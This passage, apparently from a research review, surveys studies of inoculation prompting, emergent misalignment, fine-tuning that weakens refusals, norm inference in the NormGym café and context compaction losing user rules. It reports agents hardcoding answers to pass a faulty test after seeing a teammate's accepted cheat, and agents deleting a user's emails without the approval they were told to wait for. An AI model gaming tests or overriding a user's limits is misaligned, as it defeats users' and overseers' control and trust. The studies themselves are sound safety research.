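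Part of the effect may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that even an arbitrary training prompt can confine a behaviour to requests that contain the prompt. They could not determine how much of inoculation's success this explains. It probably does not explain all of it, since irrelevant instructions did much worse than relevant ones in both of the 2025 papers.

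Desired behaviour can also be confined in this way. If every training example contains the same instruction, a model may show less of the desired behaviour when the instruction is absent. Riché and Warncke found that varying the instruction's wording sometimes restored the desired behaviour, but often increased the undesired behaviour.

### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when part of a request resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about an evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not cause this in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

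In another experiment, 90 of the training examples gave personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's, and all 90 asked for the answer in an unusual format. A model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never used the name when the instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. Some also used it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because they were responding to the instruction's wording as well as its meaning. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and the persona then returned only when the prompt's wording was very similar to that instruction.

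These results seem to conflict with the success of inoculation in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but the training methods differed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers that it produced itself, and Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences on models that learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions:

| Training data | Misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt was present |
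|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 trained on another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers and reasoning | 3.1% |

Reasoning may help because it repeats the innocent explanation, for instance that the user asked for a wrong answer. That repetition can't account for the entire difference, because the rate was only 6.3% even when the researchers removed the other model's reasoning from the training data.

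Showing the model good behaviour in other contexts also helps. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They inoculated the mixed examples, gave the clean ones varied ordinary prompts, and repeated the clean ones until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six setups, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour.

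The variety of contexts contributed to the improvement, as it did for the robot arm that learned from six tasks. Models that saw the clean examples equally often, but always with the inoculation prompt, did worse, so repetition alone did not explain the gain. Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one did more harm than the opposite error, because it allowed the model to learn the unwanted behaviour. Inoculating a clean example did little harm.

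### Personas, similar prompts and simple solutions

Researchers disagree about why a lesson spreads so widely. According to one account, a model learns features for different kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens the wrong one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that, in the pretraining data, activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters.

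*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports related features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such features brought misaligned models back close to normal. These interventions show that the features can cause broad misconduct, not merely correlate with it. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and found stories about villains and domination.

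Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training requests inside the model before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ).

Here x is the model's internal representation of the question and μ is the average representation of the training requests. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the researchers only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. If fine-tuning had switched on one general persona, closeness to the training data should not have mattered so much.

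They also looked for a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

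The results of Li and colleagues rule out a single switch that works the same way for every dataset. Several persona features that respond to different kinds of request would be consistent with both these results and the steering experiments. The format of the training data also matters. With the same content, examples written as code produced on average only about half as much misalignment as examples written as requests for advice.

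Another explanation is that training favours a general change because it is simpler than a rule with conditions. "Behave badly" fits the insecure code as well as "behave badly only when writing code" does. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, found that a model represents broad and narrow misalignment separately, and that training produces the broad form by default. According to Intelligibberish's blog summary, *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), the broad solution also fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to disturbance.

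If the broad solution wins because nothing in the data counts against it, adding harmless examples should change the outcome. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the standard questions, either plainly or with an instruction to answer in the form of a piece of Python code:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, as code | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, as code |
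|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When just 10% of the training data was ordinary conversation, the general misconduct almost disappeared, but misconduct still occurred under certain conditions. A model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, behaved similarly. It gave no bad answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the person was bored on a fishing trip. A preference for simple solutions explains why misconduct spreads broadly when the training data are uniform. The conditional misconduct shows that this preference can be overridden when some of the data contradict the simple solution.

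*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had safety training. Their insecure-code models also usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

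### When harmless training weakens a constraint

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals are meant to hold in every task. Later fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this for text models, and finds that fine-tuning on harmless recordings can have the same effect on models that process sound.

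Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly in their tests. They also note that a content filter flags examples in some of the datasets that earlier work treated as harmless. In their account, the danger depends less on the content of the data than on how training changes the model's behaviour. Harmless data did serious damage when it trained the model to answer many requests it would otherwise have refused, and when no superficial pattern in those requests could explain the change.

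In one comparison, the original model refused requests from two versions of the training data at almost the same rate, 94% and 91%. After training, the model trained on the version with a superficial pattern answered 5% of harmful requests, while the model trained on the version without one answered 69%. Each of these results comes from a single training run on one model, but the gap is very large. The model could use the pattern to learn a narrow exception to its constraint, but without the pattern it learned to refuse less in general.

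*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes several possible reasons the constraint weakens so easily. Some work suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, or only a small part of the network. There is also evidence that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned from its original training text, which is far larger than the safety training data.

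Later training can also weaken bad lessons. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned emergent misalignment from insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of bad answers fell to about 0.1% for plain questions and 0.41% for questions in the form of code. A model trained on a single mixture of one part insecure code to four parts conversation had a rate of 22% on questions in the form of code, so which lesson comes last may matter a great deal.

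## Language-model agents: inferring unstated norms and keeping stated ones

A language-model agent can gain or lose a constraint without fine-tuning or any other change to its weights. It may infer a norm by watching other agents or read a rule in its instructions. Either way, the constraint exists only in the agent's context, the text available to the model at that moment. Researchers have tested how well agents infer unstated norms and how well they keep stated rules.

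### A newcomer in a simulated café

NormGym tests whether a newcomer agent can infer a hidden norm while running errands in a grid-based café among five to nine other agents. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families. All are arbitrary, like the silly rules in earlier simulations, so that a model cannot recall them from training.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
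| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

Reaching a goal earns 10 points, each step loses 0.1 and a violation loses 20, so breaking the norm never raises the total score. The learning phase lasts 200 steps, and the newcomer starts another errand whenever it finishes one. At every step, the model chooses a move and writes down its current hypothesis about the norm. It can see the last ten steps and a few older ones that involved sanctions.

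The researchers then freeze the written belief and run six tests with new starting points and goals. Three take place in the same café and three in a layout the newcomer has never seen, such as a bank or a library. Joint success requires the newcomer to reach both of its goals without a single violation. The percentages were:

| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
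|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88 | 88 | 100 |

Four smaller open models never exceeded 4% joint success. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its score, so the main difficulty is finding the norm rather than following it. The human figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but it doesn't describe a typical person, because fifty people tried two norms each and the researchers kept only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

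Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes with queueing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms, succeeding in 48% of episodes compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents, one for each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these agents always completed their errands in the café, but their joint success was only 6.7%. With the penalties, task success fell to 10.7% and joint success rose only to 8.0%. The agents now waited on about 55% of their steps, so they seem to have learned to stand still more than to follow the norm.

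### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it was penalized for one of its own moves.

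A single act of compliance is weak evidence for any learner, but these 173 moves contradicted the model's belief. NormGym marks every violation with a red cross, so just one of these moves going unmarked was enough to refute that belief. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would have been about 1 in 80 million.

The set-up may explain part of this. The model's ten-step memory held only about 30 of the 173 moves at a time. The prompts also describe the newcomer's own sanctions in words, whereas sanctions on other agents appear as crosses in the picture. Another agent's violation is as informative as one's own, so a model that responds more to its own may be relying more on the text than on the image. Human participants mostly said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

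The models did better at ignoring habits that weren't norms. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one of those cases, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way.

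However, the models' final beliefs included much that was not part of the norm. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote, 43% were spurious and 29% only restated its instructions, such as its goals or the need to avoid collisions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of, none of which the norm required.

Fine-tuning helped only a little. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one exercise the model chose a permitted move, and in another it judged whether someone else's move broke the norm. Training on the judging exercise raised its accuracy at judging moves under new norms from 53% to 80%. In the full café test, which had three episodes for each of the 17 norms, joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes) after training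 on both exercises, and to no more than 3.9% after any other training. The trained models still hardly revised their beliefs after watching others.

### What reversed goals would add

NormGym keeps the norm fixed while varying the starting points, goals and layouts, so it tests whether a norm carries over to new errands. But every errand consists of reaching a place and then leaving, and for queueing norms that place is always the counter. A newcomer that mistook "go to the counter, then leave" for part of the norm would score no worse on any test.

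A test with reversed goals would expose that mistake. The newcomer could carry cups from the counter to the tables during the learning phase, then have to carry them back. If it had learned that cups belong on tables, it would fail the new errand, while the rule that nobody uses the left door would still apply. The test would also show whether the 29% of rules that restated the instructions are harmless or would make the agent pursue old goals in a new task.

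### How one accepted cheat spreads

Newcomers in NormGym have to discover a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studthe effect of other agents' behaviour on compliance with a rule that every agent already has in its instructions. It reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

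When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing an accepted cheat also made the other OpenAI models and two open models cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

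The habit could outlast the task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

| Second problem | Cheated, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated, after an empty record on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| For a fresh agent with only the earlier agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In another experiment, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour through networks of 256 agents while they worked on one problem. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit does not always carry over. It mostly disappeared when a new agent could not see the conversation in which the cheating began.

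Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and both probably contribute. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted also led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. The other explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat, since it contains code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Consistent with this, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

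### Whether the two results conflict

In NormGym, models learned little from other agents, whereas in Vaid's teams they copied a single teammate almost every time. The results are compatible because the models saw different kinds of behaviour. In Vaid's teams, they saw a worked example of an accepted cheat, labelled in words as successful. In NormGym, they saw other agents comply through a series of moves after which nothing happened, and had to work out what those agents were avoiding and why.

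Seeing honest teammates also did little to prevent cheating in Vaid's experiments. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, cheating rose from 0% to 14%. The record showed that obeying the rule led to failure, but it didn't show that the failed programs were correct.

Explicit statements worked better in both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in NormGym when told the norm. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabeled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 of 80 did so when an honest teammate also posted a warning. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The studies are only loosely comparable because NormGym measured beliefs as well as actions and the two used different models.

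An accepted violation can be good evidence that a rule has an exception or has lapsed. In Vaid's teams, though, the acceptance came from an automatic check that ran only the visible tests. This check didn't show whether the user still objected to cheating, so the agents that treated acceptance as permission were mistaken.

### How a summary loses a standing rule

Replacing a conversation with notes removed most of the cheating habit, but it can also remove rules the agent should keep. An agent on a long job eventually fills its context. The program running it then uses context compaction, in which a language model summarises the work so far and the agent continues without seeing anything the summary left out.

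The summary is meant to help the agent continue. In its standard request for a summary, for example, Anthropic asks for the current state, the next steps and anything learned. An agent sorting an inbox needs to know which emails it has already read, but it can take the next step without the rule "do not delete anything until I confirm", because that rule only limits what it may do.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this case after an AI researcher reported that her agent had begun deleting her emails without approval. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. One summary had left out the instruction to wait and had also changed the goal, describing the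 task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern in models from seven families. Each test session began with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of harmless exchanges followed, and then a request that would break the rule. With the whole history in view, no model ever broke a rule. After compaction, the models broke them in 30% of sessions:

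| Model | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% |

In a sample of 81 sessions with compaction, the violation rate was 0% in the 18 where the summary kept the rule and 40% in the 63 where it did not. Chen also edited the summaries by hand to test whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen removed it from the summary and in none when Chen put it back.

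The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM-5.1's summaries. These figures cover only the five rules specific to the company, which are easier to lose than general safety rules.

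### Why the measured losses differ

Wang and colleagues built a larger test called ConPACT. They inserted 15 standing constraints that a user might state, including some mere preferences, into long records of chats, tool use and online research. Summaries of these records kept only 17% of the constraints on average.

That average covers eight ways of shortening a history. Two of them, keeping only the last five turns and deleting individual words, do not write a summary, and both lost almost every constraint. Without these two, the average is about 23%. The best result was 98%, for GPT-5.4 mini on research records, but the same model kept under 7% of the constraints in chats when given the same request for a summary.

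Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that this also happens in realistic long tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no reuse of the original in any form. On average, the first summary dropped almost one of the three rules and the tenth dropped almost two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

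They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Those summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. Together, the two studies give a wide range:

| Material | Share of constraints kept |
|---|---|
| Many separate chats joined together | 0–28%, depending on the method |
| Records of tool use | 0–88% |
| Records of online research | 0–98% |
| Rebuilding a program, first summary | About 69% |
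| Rebuilding a program, tenth summary | About 36% |
| Real coding sessions | 81% |

Part of the difference comes from the task. Wang and colleagues usually stated a constraint once, in the first message, and followed it with about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of material that often had nothing to do with it. A typical summary was less than a hundredth as long. The methods lost far fewer constraints with shorter histories, and some kept around 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long. In real sessions, the constraints usually concern the project that the summary describes.

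Repeated summaries lose more rules, but later summaries lose a smaller share on average than the first. After ten summaries, 36% of the rules were left. Only about 3% would have been left if every summary had lost as large a share of the remaining rules as the first did. A rule that gets into the first summary therefore probably has a good chance of being copied into the next.

Models also differ greatly in how many rules their summaries leave out. In the program-rebuilding task, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex is the oldest model in the study, and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries.

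Retention also varied by type of constraint. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what to touch. Requirements about what to build are closer to task goals than to standing constraints, and they made up over a third of the 269 constraints. The overall figure of 81% therefore overstates the retention of standing constraints.

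Chen found that compaction raised violations of company rules, such as writing only in English or staying under a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models' training already makes them tend to follow general safety rules, so they can often do without the written versions, but it doesn't prepare them in the same way for rules specific to one workplace.

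An agent that loses a rule often gets the same task score. Salle and colleagues varied how often compaction occurred and found little effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because an agent can reread its own files to see what it has done. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with compaction fits this explanation, since an agent can still observe a game's rules after a summary omits them, but a user's instruction may exist only in the deleted conversation.

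A lost rule doesn't explain every violation either. Some agents cheated in the program-rebuilding task, but they started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in context. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes cause its loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

### Storing constraints apart from the task

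One remedy is to keep constraints in a separate list that compaction cannot change, and to add the list to the context after every summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents too cautious. With the rule pinned, they completed 99% of permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

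Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, build the list automatically from the user's messages. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. To measure compliance, they asked a model to choose between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it, so a model that knew nothing of the constraint would be right about half the time. The percentages of correct choices were:

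| What the model could see | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history without the constraint | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| The full history with the constraint in the first message | 65 | 71 | 59 |
| A summary | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| A summary and the separate list | 96 | 96 | 93 |

The list did better than the full history, so a larger context would not solve the problem by itself. A constraint 100,000 tokens back has much less effect than one just before the request. Chen's models obeyed every rule when the full history was in context, but those histories were only a few thousand tokens long.

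Keeping a rule in an agent's context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. In Vaid's experiments, every agent's instructions banned cheating, but most agents cheated once a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Separate storage also requires first deciding which instructions are standing constraints. Chen's method needs a rule that the program can quote, and Chen excludes implicit constraints from its scope. Wang and colleagues use a small model to classify instructions by whether they would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. "Show me the draft before sending anything from now on" would still apply, while a request to shorten a particular email would not.

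This is the farm learner's problem again, except that the model has only the wording to go on. If a farmer says "go round the plot" during the apple job, the model cannot tell from the words whether the instruction also covers crates. The small model is instructed to discard doubtful cases, so it would probably discard this one, and the agent might later trample the plot. A model that kept doubtful cases would avoid that mistake, but it might also store "put everything in the barn", which would then interfere with the crate job. The retention score would not count the second mistake, because it measures only which constraints are missing from the list, not which ones should not be there.

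Constraints also expire. "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying when the user gives the go-ahead. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing one the user has withdrawn.

A norm that an agent learns by watching others is even harder to store correctly, because no user message contains it. NormGym's newcomers keep a separate record of the norm by carrying their written belief about it into every test. Claude Opus 5's record included an unnecessary exit route and harmless areas of floor to avoid. Protecting the record from compaction would preserve those mistakes along with the norm.
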